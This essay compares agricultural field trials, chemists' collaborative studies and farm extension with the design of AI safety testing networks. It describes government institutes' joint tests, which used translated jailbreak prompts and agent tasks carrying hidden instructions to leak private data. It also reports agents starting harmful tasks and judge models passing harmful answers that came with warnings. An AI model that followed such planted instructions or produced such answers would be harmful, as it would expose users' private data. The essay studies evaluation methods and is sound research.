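Fields and seasons differ, so some disagreement between sites is information about the crop variety. But chemists who analyse portions of the same bag of fertiliser should get the same result. By the 1880s many American states required manufacturers to state the nutrients in their fertiliser, and employed chemists to check. The chemists used different methods, especially for phosphate, and got different results, so the same product could pass in one state and fail in the next. In 1884 state and federal chemists founded the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists to agree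 on common methods.

The association, now AOAC International, tests a method before making it official. In a collaborative study, laboratories, usually at least eight, receive coded portions of the same materials and follow the same written instructions. Some portions are hidden duplicates. Differences between duplicates within a laboratory show the method's repeatability, and differences across laboratories show its reproducibility. A method can have excellent repeatability and poor reproducibility if each laboratory consistently makes a different mistake.

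William Horwitz, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared the results of many such studies and found a surprisingly regular pattern. The spread between laboratories depended mostly on the concentration of the substance, and much less on what the substance was or how the chemists measured it. The Horwitz equation predicts the standard deviation between laboratories, as a percentage of the average result:

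predicted spread = 2^(1 − 0.5 × log₁₀ C),

where C is the concentration as a fraction of the sample's mass. For a nutrient that makes up 1 per cent of a fertiliser, C is 0.01 and the predicted spread is 4 per cent. For a pesticide residue at one part per million, C is 0.000001 and the spread is 16 per cent. It doubles each time the concentration falls by a factor of a hundred.

Chemists divide the spread they observe between laboratories by the spread an equation predicts. A ratio above 2 usually means that the method, or its instructions, needs work. A ratio well below 0.5 is also suspicious, since the laboratories may have consulted each other. The equation has no generally accepted theoretical basis and works less well at very high and very low concentrations, but committees can use it to judge how much disagreement is normal. AI testing has no equivalent yet, so nobody can say whether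 a difference of five percentage points between two competent laboratories is large.

### The AI institutes' joint tests

The best evidence on making tests comparable comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This network of government AI institutes began joint testing in late 2024 under its former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

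The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a test of school mathematics problems, all three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Americans scored it at 96.4 per cent, the British at 94.8 and the Singaporeans at 89.9.

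The institutes met weekly, shared their code and read each other's transcripts. They traced the differences to the maximum length of the model's answers and the way the software picked out the final number. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Nearly two-thirds of the errors in its first result had come from the test set-up. The standard deviation between the three institutes fell from 3.4 percentage points to 0.9.

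On a reading comprehension test, the institutes each chose their own instructions for the model to see how much the choice affected the score. The British institute used basic instructions and scored the model at 73.3, while the American institute spent longer refining its instructions and scored it at 82.7. Each reported a margin of error of less than half a point. Each institute would probably get a similar score if it repeated its own test, but the margins did not account for the difference of more than nine points between institutes.

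#### Ten languages

In the second exercise, institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested how well two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). People who knew the languages scored the answers, and so did a third AI model, the "judge".

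On average, 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. But translation had changed the meaning of some prompts. A request to "forge" somebody's handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent. Another prompt, about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, made no sense to the Canadian team because the poem is out of copyright in Canada.

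The judge model disagreed with human annotators on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 19 per cent in Japanese. Often the model under test had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge had passed the answer because of the warning. The Japanese institute gave detailed figures for 400 prompts. Its annotators found 111 unacceptable answers from the two models, and the judge passed 59 of them. The judge never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, so the real disagreement may have been larger.

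If a judge errs mainly by passing answers that people would reject, a hub could save time by accepting its rejections and having people read only the answers it passed. The hub would first have to check that this pattern held in each language, because in the next exercise judges were stricter than people in Mandarin.

#### AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the network's largest so far. In the part that Singapore led, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked directly for help with fraud. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger.

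The agents behaved safely in about 46 and 23 per cent of tasks. These averages are hard to interpret because safe behaviour meant refusing some tasks and completing others. French testers recommended reporting each type of task separately. Software failures also confused the results. In Farsi, agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it because a translated tool did not work. The Canadian team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

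Disagreement over scoring grew as well. One judge model scored 15 to 36 per cent of tasks differently from human annotators, depending on the language, and the other 23 to 41 per cent. The annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some forced every case into "pass" or "fail", while others were readier to mark a case as impossible to judge.

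Mostly, one institute annotated each language, so a difference between two languages might reflect a difference between two teams. The organisers dealt with this partly by having Australia, Japan and Korea check Singapore's scores in English. India did not take part, and the Singaporean institute handled Hindi.

Britain led the cybersecurity part. British, Australian and European Union testers ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They agreed on baseline settings, then each changed some of them. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate far more than anything else. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference.

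Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's success rate and hardly affected Model F's. Model F had other settings that limited its randomness, so the two models were not tested under the same conditions even at the same temperature. The report's closing summary swaps the two models' names, an error that an outside reviewer might have caught.

Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, much as the breeders' formula would predict. More attempts could not correct the errors caused by faulty puzzles. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Another required downloading a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13 per cent of Model E's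 failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. Seah and colleagues suggest that testers consider excluding such puzzles, as the rice project excludes a flooded field.

These exercises were designed to improve methods, and they found faults that no institute would easily have found alone. They are less useful for measuring how much laboratories disagree. Only the first produced published scores from several laboratories for the same model on the same test, and it included three laboratories, far fewer than the eight that chemists expect.

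### A common protocol for the example institute

Twice a year, before each programme meeting, the example institute's ten evaluation partners could run a joint round under rules like these:

1. **Settings.** The hub fixes the model versions, instructions, temperature, answer length and scoring software before the round starts, and everyone uses the same package.
2. **Trial run.** Each laboratory first runs a short test on a model whose correct score the hub knows. If its score is more than 2 points away, it finds the cause before continuing. The three institutes in the 2024 exercise came within 2 points of each other once they had corrected their mathematics test.
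3. **Checks.** Every test includes an older downloadable model that stays the same for three years, the newest model in wide use, and the one that local hospitals or courts actually use. The hub gives the laboratories access to all the models under code names.
4. **Repetition.** Each laboratory runs its own local test and those of two other partners, five times each.
5. **Scoring.** Two native speakers score each answer separately, without seeing the judge model's verdict. Every team also scores the same 200 answers in English.
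6. **Monitoring.** A researcher from another partner reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts from each laboratory and recommends accepting or rejecting its data. This happens before anyone reveals which model is which. If a task is broken, the hub removes it for all models.
7. **Returns.** Laboratories send back complete transcripts, including failed runs. The hub withholds the next round's tests from any that do not, and publishes the proportion of data it received.
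8. **Decision.** A committee that includes nobody who designed or ran the tests decides what the institute will recommend to users.

The shared English answers are meant to distinguish strict scorers from unsafe models. Suppose the Tamil team passes 70 per cent of a model's Tamil answers and the Bengali team passes 80 per cent of its Bengali answers. If the Tamil team also passes 10 percentage points fewer of the shared answers, the model may be equally safe in both languages. If the two teams agree on the shared answers, the model or the translation probably explains the difference, and the hub can ask a second group of Tamil speakers to check the prompts.

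If two people at each of the ten partners spend four weeks on each round, two rounds a year would take about 3.6 person-years. At 200,000 dollars per researcher, this comes to around 730,000 dollars, or 3 per cent of the partners' money. After several rounds, the hub would know how much results normally vary between laboratories for each kind of test, and could set limits as the sugarcane researchers did.

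The protocol does not work for unreleased models, which only the hub can test. The hub would be like a breeder with twelve plots at one site. To improve on this, it could have two of its own teams set up the test separately, without sharing code until both had finished. It would be better still to have an allied institute with access to the same model run the test, because its staff would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

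## Keeping tests representative and independent

Tests that follow a common protocol exactly can still mislead if laboratories run them in places unlike those where people will use the product, or if the organisation running them also made the product. Critics have accused India's coordinated projects of both faults.

### Trial sites in the wrong places

In *Trial Testing Sites in the All India Coordinated Projects*, a chapter of *Seeds of Choice* (1998), Packwood, Virk and Witcombe compared the sites of crop trials in the early 1990s with official figures on where farmers grew each crop. They divided each crop's total area in the districts that had a trial site by its total area in the districts that grew the most of it, counting one district for each trial site. Groundnut scored 51 per cent, sorghum 44, rice 43, pearl millet 34 and chickpea 29. The largest growing districts were widely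 spread, so placing trials there would not have crowded the sites together.

Some of the mismatches between states were extreme:

| Crop | State | Share of the crop's area | Share of trial sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl millet | Rajasthan | 46% | 7% |
| Pearl millet | Delhi | almost none | 4% |
| Groundnut | Andhra Pradesh | 27% | 10% |
| Groundnut | Bihar | 0.1% | 12% |
| Chickpea | Madhya Pradesh | 32% | 8% |
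| Chickpea | Punjab | 1% | 9% |

The projects held trials where research stations already existed, which explains Delhi's share. In Rajasthan, drought ruined many trials. Packwood and colleagues suggested planting a second copy of each trial there, irrigated with about as much water as an average year's rain, and using its results only if the main trial failed. Sorghum sites matched the country's climatic zones almost perfectly, but the project averaged results across all of India as if it were one zone, so it could easily overlook a variety that did well in only one region.

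The trial plots were also unlike farmers' fields. Pearl millet trials yielded over 1 tonne per hectare more than farms in the same districts, and sorghum trials over 2 tonnes more. Better varieties could not explain so large a gap, and the districts with trials were only slightly more productive than the rest of India. Most of the difference came from fertiliser, insecticide and careful management. These conditions can change which variety performs best. Maldandi, an old and popular sorghum, did poorly in trials with the recommended chemicals, but a scientist at an international research centre near Hyderabad told Packwood and colleagues that it came top without them.

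Most projects made the problem worse by ignoring any trial with an average yield below the state's, even though roughly half of farmers' fields also fall below that average. The official reasoning was that farmers should adopt a new variety together with fertiliser and other inputs, so trials should test them together. But many farmers could not afford the inputs, or sensibly refused to risk the money on a crop that might fail.

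These figures are more than thirty years old, and the 2015 guidelines accept low yields from sites with poor soil. The sites seem to have been harder to change than the guidelines. ICAR's *Reorientation of All India Coordinated Crop Improvement Projects* (2019) still recommended that the rice project relocate its centres.

AI testers can easily make the same mistakes. University researchers tend to work in large cities and know people at teaching hospitals. Suppose that eight of ten test sites for a medical chatbot are teaching hospitals, where 90 per cent of its answers are acceptable, and two are rural clinics, where 70 per cent are. The average across sites is 86 per cent. But if rural clinics account for 70 per cent of actual use, only 76 per cent of the answers users get are acceptable. Testers who throw out misspelt messages, or messages that mix two languages, make much the same mistake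 as the coordinators did with low-yielding trials.

Weighting results by use corrects the average only if there are enough rural sites to measure. It is also the wrong method for tests of deliberate misuse, because an attacker will look for the language in which a safeguard is weakest. For those tests, the hub should report the worst result across languages.

### Accepting a poor entry or rejecting a good one

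Even in trials held in the right places, a poor variety can pass because of a lucky season, or a good one fail because of an unlucky one. Raising the pass mark lets fewer poor varieties through but rejects more good ones.

Several Indian projects required a new variety to beat the best check variety by 10 per cent. Witcombe, Virk and Raj wrote in *Resource Allocation and Efficiency of the Varietal Testing System*, another chapter of *Seeds of Choice*, that this was much too strict. Breeders typically raise yields by about 1 per cent a year, so breeding one variety that deserves to pass might take a decade. The chapter cites a simulation by Talbot of 100 varieties grown at ten sites for two years, in which a difference between two varieties had to reach 7 per cent to be statistically significant. The true fifth-best variety had a 30 per cent chance of ranking outside the top third and a 7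 per cent chance of ranking in the bottom third.

With the same precision, and assuming that errors follow the usual bell curve, the chances of passing are roughly these:

| True advantage over the check | Must beat the check by 10% | Must beat the check by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 8% |
| 5% | 8% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |

The strict rule almost never accepts a worthless variety, but it rejects half of the varieties that are exactly as good as it requires. At this precision, such a variety has well under a 1 per cent chance of yielding less than the check, so Witcombe and colleagues overstate their case when they call that probability high. The chance would be higher with only a few sites. Under the lenient rule, if 60 worthless varieties enter, about five will pass by luck, which is a good reason to test the winners again.

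A pass mark based on yield alone can also reject varieties that farmers would want for other reasons. One pearl millet, ICTP 8203, fell far short of a 10 per cent yield lead and yielded slightly less than the trial average. The project released it anyway, and farmers in three states widely adopted it because it ripens very early and has large grains.

The right pass mark depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A farmer who dislikes a new rice can go back to the old one next season, so accepting a few poor varieties does limited harm. A hospital may not notice for months that its chatbot gives dangerous advice, which justifies a stricter rule. But rejecting a good safeguard also does harm if the alternative is a worse one, or none. Testing at more sites reduces both kinds of chance error, but it doesn't remove the bias that comes from testing only at teaching hospitals.

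### The dispute over gene-edited rice

On 4 May 2025 India's agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, announced two rice varieties made by altering the plants' own DNA without adding genes from another species. ICAR's Indian Agricultural Research Institute in New Delhi developed one of them, Pusa DST-1, from a popular variety called MTU 1010, mainly to tolerate salty and alkaline soil. According to ICAR-IIRR's *DRR Dhan 100 (Kamala)*, the Indian Institute of Rice Research in Hyderabad developed the other from Samba Mahsuri. The Hyderabad institute also publishes the results of the national rice trials, and the title page of ICAR-IIRR's *Progress Report, 2020, Vol.1, Varietal Improvement* (2021) lists both institutes.

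On 30 October the Coalition for a GM-Free India, a network that campaigns against genetically modified crops, accused ICAR of "scientific fraud". The coalition had reviewed the project's reports for 2023 and 2024 site by site. According to Down To Earth's *Centre’s claims about gene-edited rice varieties don’t match up*, the coalition found that Pusa DST-1 had yielded no more than its parent in salty soil and only 1.6 per cent more in alkaline soil, whereas the government had promised 20 to 30 per cent. ICAR at first dismissed the charges as baseless and blamed an "anti-development agenda", according to Ray's *ICAR’s claims on genome-edited rice varieties not scientific*, published the same day.

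ICAR's full reply came on 26 November, a date given in The Week's *ICAR rebuts bias charges in gene-edited rice trials defends evaluation process* (2025). The document, Press Information Bureau's *Response to the allegations of bias*, answers the critics point by point. Much of the disagreement is about which sites to count:

| Comparison with the parent variety | ICAR's figure | Critics' figure |
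|---|---|---|
| Pusa DST-1, alkaline soil, 2024 | +14.7% (5 southern sites) | +1.6% (8 sites in three zones) |
| Pusa DST-1, inland salty soil, 2024 | +9.7% (1 southern site) | Too few sites to judge |
| Pusa DST-1, coastal salty soil, 2024 | +30.4% (2 southern sites) | No advantage in any zone |
| Pusa DST-1, normal soil, 2023 | +0.3% (13 southern sites) | −4.6% (about 20 sites) |
| Kamala, southern zone, 2023 | +9.1% (7 sites) | +4.3% (all southern sites) |

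In alkaline soil, for example, ICAR compared average yields of 3,731 and 3,254 kilograms per hectare.

#### Which zones to count

ICAR's main defence rests on the target environment, the conditions in which farmers are meant to use a variety. Under the rice project's 2017 rules, a line of this kind should match its parent in ordinary traits and beat it in the improved one, in states where the parent is already approved. ICAR took those states to mean the southern zone. Neither parent is suited to the whole country, so a national average is of little use in judging whether southern farmers should switch. The critics were also wrong to hold Pusa DST-1's ordinary yield against it, since its breeders had promised only that it would do better in bad soil.

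But the critics had some reason to look further north. Ray reported that the two varieties were recommended for release in 14 states, far more than the southern zone contains. If ICAR wants farmers outside that zone to grow them, results from those areas ought to count. On alkaline soil, ICAR found Pusa DST-1 no better than its parent in the two other zones where it was tested.

#### Which sites to leave out

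The zone rule doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Kamala was tested at 23 sites in the main season of 2023, and ICAR used the results from 14 of them. When the critics included every site, they found that Kamala did significantly worse than its parent in the eastern and central zones. At the sites ICAR used, it did 15 per cent better in the eastern zone (five sites) and 47 per cent better in the central zone (two sites). ICAR did not dispute the critics' arithmetic, but replied that the remaining trials had not been run properly or had produced unusable data.

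That may well be true, and some of the exclusions were clearly sensible. In 2024 the trial included the variety Samba Mahsuri as two separate entries, and the project left out sites where the two gave different yields. Results from a site where the same variety gives different yields can't be trusted for comparing different varieties. But the reply gives no limit for how far apart the two yields could be before a site was left out.

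The coastal result is harder to accept. ICAR left out three of the five southern sites because salt levels were too low or because of the monitoring team's report, and the 30 per cent advantage comes from the other two. One was Vytilla, whose inland trial ICAR had rejected the same season because of heavy rain. The two trials may have been in different fields, but the reply does not explain why ICAR accepted one and rejected the other. Without Vytilla's inland trial, the inland result rests on one season at one site, Gangavathi. The breeders had too little seed to test for salt tolerance in 2023, and ICAR says one year is enough for lines of this type.

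ICAR also says it counted only sites whose data were "statistically significant", a term it should have defined. It counted one site where Kamala merely equalled its parent, so it probably meant that a trial had to be precise enough, which is good practice. Counting only sites where the two varieties differed significantly would exaggerate the result badly. For example, suppose a new line is truly 3 per cent better everywhere, and a single site can detect only differences of about 13 per cent. The few sites that show a significant difference will then show an average advantage of about 13 per cent.

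ICAR's own averages support the critics on whether Kamala ripens 20 days earlier, as promised. In the southern zone, it flowered 12 days earlier than its parent in the main season of 2023 and about five or six days earlier in the next two seasons. On yield, ICAR fairly complains that the critics ignored the winter trials of 2023–24, in which Kamala yielded 22 per cent more than its parent at eight sites.

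The published figures support a modest claim that Kamala yields more in the south, and a weaker one that Pusa DST-1 tolerates bad soil there. They don't establish fraud, but they don't support the minister's talk of a second Green Revolution either. ICAR deserves credit for publishing the site results that its critics used against it.

### Fixed rules and outside testers

ICAR could have avoided much of this argument by writing down more of its rules before planting. The 2017 rules covered the zone, but they could also have set the minimum salt level for a valid trial, the largest acceptable gap between two plantings of the same variety, and the number of sites needed to support a claim. If they had required at least three sites, for example, neither salt-tolerance result would have counted, and ICAR would have had to test for another year.

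Written rules would not show whether people had applied them fairly. The monitoring teams have to use their judgement, and their members may know which result their employer hopes for. ICAR bred both lines, organised the trials, chose which sites to count and answered the complaints. Code numbers and visiting experts reduce the risk of bias but cannot remove the suspicion of it. ICAR invited doubters to see the rice growing at its institutes, but this does not replace testing by someone outside ICAR.

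A hub with a product to defend may also treat its critics badly. Venugopal Badaravada, who represented farmers on ICAR's governing body, said nobody had established the benefits of the new rice. ICAR removed him a day later, according to Down To Earth's *ICAR’s claims exposed by its own data*. The order cited his earlier allegations of corruption, so the rice may not have been the reason, but other members probably noticed the timing.

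The coalition asked for an independent review of the data and methods, which could settle whether ICAR had good reasons for leaving out each site. Only new trials, run by people who answer to neither ICAR nor the campaigners, could show whether the yields can be reproduced. Those testers would also need fixed rules for choosing sites, or their selection would be open to dispute like the other two.

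The Wire's *ICAR Tightens Publication Rules After Dispute Over Genome-Edited Rice Data* reported in February 2026 that ICAR was drafting guidelines to discourage its scientists from sending results to international journals without full confidence in them. The guidelines might prevent some premature claims, but the disputed figures came from ICAR's official trial reports, and a minister made the boldest claims.

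### Rules for an AI testing network

An AI safety institute could easily end up in ICAR's position. India's plans, for example, include both building safety tools and testing AI systems. If its institute built a deepfake detector and then announced that the detector had passed the institute's own tests, outsiders would have little reason to believe it.

The hub should therefore publish a description of the target environment before testing starts, precise enough that an outsider could tell whether a site belongs to it. "Nurses in district hospitals who type notes in Tamil and English on a phone" is about right, while "Indian hospitals" is too vague. The description should also state how many sites must be tested to support a claim and what would disqualify a site. Somebody other than the developer should write it, since a developer could choose a target narrow enough for the product to pass.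 The institute's recommendation should cover only the target environment.

The hub should also publish every result, including those it excludes. For each excluded site or task, it can give the score, the reason and the name of whoever made the decision. It can also report the average with and without the exclusions. The exclusions hardly matter if the two averages are close, but readers will know to examine them if the averages differ as much as Kamala's did in central India. Some questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish, but the hub can still publish the number of exclusions and let an outsider with security clearance read what it withholds.

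The people who build a safeguard should not choose its tests, run them or decide which results to drop. But they know its weak points best, so testers should ask for their advice beforehand and let them comment afterwards. Tests also need checking by someone other than their designers. A laboratory that has spent two years on a benchmark is badly placed to judge whether high scores on it mean fewer accidents in hospitals, so another partner should check.

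Independent testing is fairly easy to arrange when a partner built the product, because the hub can ask a different partner to test it. It is harder when the hub built it. In the example institute, all 12 partners depend on the hub for money, and a laboratory may worry that giving a safeguard the hub favours a failing result would put its next contract at risk. The hub could avoid the problem by not building products, though it would lose some good engineers. Otherwise it should send its products to a body it does not fund, such as another country's institute, and test that institute's products in return. Four outside tests a year at 150,000 dollars each would cost 600,000 dollars, or 1.5 per cent of the budget.

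## Getting findings to the people who use them

A fair test of a chatbot can't help a hospital that never hears the result. The Hatch Act addressed the same problem in American agriculture by requiring experiment stations to publish bulletins. The extension service, created in 1914, added people who could take the stations' findings to farmers, look at their fields and answer their questions. Many countries have since tried to do the same, with very mixed results.

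### County agents and campus specialists

An American extension agent works from an office in the county, visits farms, holds meetings and looks at the diseased leaves that people bring in. When she can't answer a question, she asks a specialist at the land-grant college. Each specialist covers one subject, such as wheat diseases or dairy feeding, and often works in the same department as the researchers. Some specialists run trials themselves. The Kansas City Fed's *Research drives long-term ag productivity gains* describes one, Warren, who is investigating whether cotton could replace maize in the Oklahoma panhandle. He thinks cotton could earn as much with a third of the water.

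The federal government distributes extension money to the states largely by formula, and the states have to match it. Counties commonly provide the office and part of the extension agent's salary. Negotiating a budget with three contributors is tedious, but a county that pays part of the salary has a reason to complain if the agent isn't useful.

The agents' best-known method, the demonstration on an ordinary farm, is older than the 1914 act. In 1903 Seaman Knapp of the Department of Agriculture arranged for a farmer near Terrell, Texas, to grow crops by Knapp's methods on part of his land, and local businessmen put up money to cover any loss. The farmer made a profit, and his neighbours could see the result. Such demonstrations also test the advice in public, because a method that works only at the research station will fail on the farm.

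Agents also carry problems back. If several farmers report the same unfamiliar wilt, the agent tells the specialist, who can raise it with research colleagues. Cash (2001), in *'In order to aid in diffusing useful and practical information...'*, calls extension a boundary organisation, meaning one that works between scientists and the people who make decisions. He studied its part in managing the High Plains Aquifer, the underground water that farmers on the Great Plains pump for irrigation. According to an earlier version of the paper, boundary organisations not only passed on information but also coordinated who produced which data and models, helped to settle the line between science and decision-making, connected local, state and national bodies, and were accountable to both scientists and decision-makers. Cash credits them with helping to control the aquifer's depletion in some parts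 of the region, though he describes his study as a preliminary test.

Universities can lose interest in this work. Anderson, Malone and Akridge, in *Strategies for Land-Grant Universities to Foster Public Trust*, warn that universities reward journal articles and grants more than work on users' problems. State funding for land-grant research, teaching and extension stayed flat from 2008 to 2018 while state budgets grew by 35 per cent. Purdue University now charges large agribusiness firms for some extension programmes, which seems reasonable. An AI safety hub could likewise charge a bank for advice while giving the same advice free to a rural clinic.

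### The World Bank's training-and-visit system

From the mid-1970s the World Bank promoted a much more regimented kind of extension, called training and visit, in more than 70 countries. *Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder, 2004) describes how it worked. Every two weeks, specialists taught the field agents a few messages to pass on. The agents then visited selected "contact farmers" on fixed days, and the contact farmers were supposed to teach their neighbours. Several layers of supervisors checked that the visits took place.

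The new system sensibly freed extension agents from collecting statistics and handling loan paperwork for governments, so they could concentrate on giving advice. But supervisors could check only whether agents had turned up, and the farmers, who could judge the advice, had no say over the agents. Agents often had nothing new to tell farmers, who didn't want such frequent visits. Researchers worked for separate organisations that competed with extension for money, and seasonal workshops did little to change what the researchers studied.

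Training and visit extension cost 25 to 40 per cent more than the services it replaced. Governments cut the budget when the World Bank's money ran out, and most of the new services collapsed. *The Rise and Fall of Training and Visit Extension* (Anderson, Feder and Ganguly, 2006) gives high running costs as the main reason for the collapse. Nobody could show clearly what the extension agents had achieved, so finance ministers had little reason to pay for them.

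### Returns to extension in the United States

Estimated returns to extension in the United States are very high. In their study of research funding, Huffman and Evenson also estimated that 10 per cent more extension staff raised farm productivity by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent. They calculated that a dollar of staff time added about 29 dollars to farm output in the first year. This roughly matches their averages, which imply that 1 per cent more staff in a typical state would have cost about 60,000 dollars a year in 1984 prices and added nearly 2 million dollars to the first year's output.

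The estimated return of 29 dollars per dollar spent is probably too high. The cost includes only staff time, and the model uses staff per thousand farms. When farms merge, that ratio rises even if the state hires nobody, and bigger farms may be more productive for other reasons, so some of the measured gain may not come from extension. The result supports paying for extension, but a hub should not expect the same return.

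In *Research Proximity and Productivity*, Kantor and Whalley (2019) studied how distance from an agricultural experiment station affected the productivity of farmland. The stations opened at existing colleges, so nobody had chosen the sites with the stations in mind. Land near a new station became more productive for about 20 years, after which the advantage shrank until it had largely disappeared. Kantor and Whalley conclude that extension, cars and telephones helped findings reach farms further away. All three spread in the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much extension contributed. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that nearness still mattered where stations concentrated on basic research and where few farmers used the latest technology.

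Distance matters much less for AI, since a hospital anywhere can download a report. The harder problem is that its staff have no time to read it and may not understand it. So people who know hospitals are probably more important to a hub than an office in every district.

### Awareness, adoption and yields

Before a finding does any good, somebody has to hear of it, understand it and use it, and it then has to work. Evaluations that measure different stages of this process can have results that seem to conflict but are consistent.

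*Does Agricultural Extension Pay?* (Feder, Slade and Lau, 1987) compared farms in two neighbouring areas of north-west India, one with the training and visit system and the other with an older system. It estimated a return of at least 15 per cent on the extra spending. Because the study covered only two areas, anything else that helped one of them in those years could look like an effect of extension.

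The World Bank's *Agricultural Extension* (1999) reports on a 1997 survey of Kenyan households that had also been surveyed in 1982 and 1990. An earlier study had found remarkably high returns to extension in Kenya, but the evaluators found no significant effect on productivity. A lack of funds had seriously disrupted field work for almost all of 1996, but 60 per cent of contact farmers had noticed no change in the service.

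Researchers have also run randomised experiments on whether farmers teach each other. *Seeing is believing?* (Kondylis, Mueller and Zhu, 2017) describes one in Mozambique, where contact farmers in some villages took a three-day course on a new technology, while those in other villages had only the usual contact with agents. In Malawi, researchers mapped who knew whom in 200 villages and varied how two farmers in each village were chosen for training in pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2016) and a later IPA summary, both titled *Making networks work for policy*, report the results.

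| Place | Contact and awareness | Adoption | Yield or productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west India | – | – | Wheat lead over the neighbouring area rose from 3.0% to 9.3% in four years |
| Kenya | 2% of farmers met an agent in the fields at least monthly; the plan was 20–30% | Over 80% of farmers who knew of a practice had adopted it | No measurable effect |
| Mozambique | – | Large rise among trained farmers, little change among others | – |
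| Malawi | Households that knew both trained farmers were 8.4 points more likely to have heard of pit planting | 3.8% of other farmers in ordinary villages by the second season, 3.6 points more where researchers used the social map | Trained farmers' maize yields were 11.5% higher than those of similar untrained farmers |

The Kenyan service mostly failed at the first stages. Farmers already knew the simple advice about maize, and few learned the more complex practices. The high adoption rate among farmers who knew about a practice suggests that lack of information held others back, though farmers who wanted a practice may have been more likely to find out about it. Farmers generally called the advice useful, but most who received it had not applied it. A hub that asks hospitals whether its report was useful will therefore learn very little about whether they applied the findings.

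In Malawi, the trained farmers talked to their neighbours, but few neighbours started using the pits. The social map, designed to find well-connected farmers, worked better when both trained farmers were well connected, so that many households knew two people who could vouch for the method. Even so, adoption rose only from about 4 to 7 per cent by the second season. In 45 per cent of the villages where agents had chosen the trained farmers in the usual way, nobody else was using the pits by the end. The yield gain applies to the trained farmers, who had also received a small reward for trying pits in the first year, and it disappeared where rainfall was highest.

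Choosing the right people to pass on findings, and paying them, can help. An earlier report on the Mozambique work, also called *Seeing is Believing?*, found in preliminary results that women adopted 10 per cent more techniques when the contact farmer was a woman. *Incentivizing Social Learning for the Diffusion of Sustainable Agriculture* reports that in Burkina Faso, offering trained farmers money for each technique their peers adopted raised adoption by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

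More complicated knowledge spreads less easily. Farmer field schools teach pest control to groups of 20 to 25 farmers over a season. Anderson and Feder cite a Philippine study that found little of this knowledge reached other farmers. People can also have good reason to refuse advice. J-PAL, a centre for randomised trials, describes seaweed farmers in Bali who kept to their usual spacing because an extension programme's advice would have raised their yields but lowered their profits.

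### Who uses AI safety findings

At least four groups use AI safety findings, and they need different things. Developers can correct a fault for all their customers at once, so they need an example they can reproduce. Government testers reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent directly to OpenAI, and an intermediary like an agricultural extension agent would only have slowed the repair.

Many hospitals, banks and other organisations deploy models, but few employ anyone who reads AI research. They need to know whether to buy a product, which setting to change and how much staff time this will take. Regulators need a test with a known margin of error and a pass mark they can defend against a company's lawyers. Incident responders, such as a national computer emergency team or a hospital's own security staff, need to recognise a fault quickly and know whom to call.

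A hub should therefore not send everyone the same report. It also can't send everyone every finding, since some are too dangerous to publish.

### What AI institutes do now

Government institutes have mostly distributed tools and documents. Britain's institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free in May 2024 and has since helped to build a public library of ready-made tests. Japan's institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Like CIMMYT's free wheat lines, these resources are useful to people who already have the skills to work with them. A laboratory can install Inspect in an afternoon, but a district hospital probably has nobody who knows how to use it.

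Singapore has tried something closer to agriculture's demonstrations on real farms. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. The testers worked with real products and with people who had other work to do. The foundation then published the lessons so that other organisations could see how ones like them had handled testing.

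A good measure of such programmes would be how many organisations changed a product or a setting because of a test, and whether the fault then became less common. This would be better than counting downloads or attendance, which would be much like the World Bank's supervisors counting visits.

### Frazier's proposal for AI extension

In *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age?*, Frazier (2025) proposes that Congress direct American public universities to run AI extension programmes for small businesses. Staff would go into local communities, show owners how AI could help them, and teach them to judge products and spot exaggerated claims. They would also warn owners about risks such as hiring tools that favour applicants for bad reasons. Frazier, a legal scholar, worries mainly that small firms will fall behind large ones, so his proposal aims largely to get small firms to adopt AI.

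The proposal is attractive because shopkeepers lack the means to study AI, just as farmers lack the means to breed wheat, and land-grant universities already have offices and some trust in rural areas. But promoting AI may conflict with warning people about it. Anderson and Feder describe extension agents who spent their time promoting supplies on which they earned a commission. An extension agent for AI whose managers count how many firms have started using it would have a similar reason to say little about its faults.

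Frazier gives no budget for a national service. If an agent costs $150,000 a year including travel, one in each of about 3,100 counties would cost $465 million a year, considerably more than the federal government spends on Hatch research. The agents would also need frequent retraining and would struggle to keep up with new AI products, whereas training-and-visit agents ran out of new messages. Frazier wants universities to focus more on small businesses, but he doesn't explain how a problem an agent noticed in a shop would reach a researcher.

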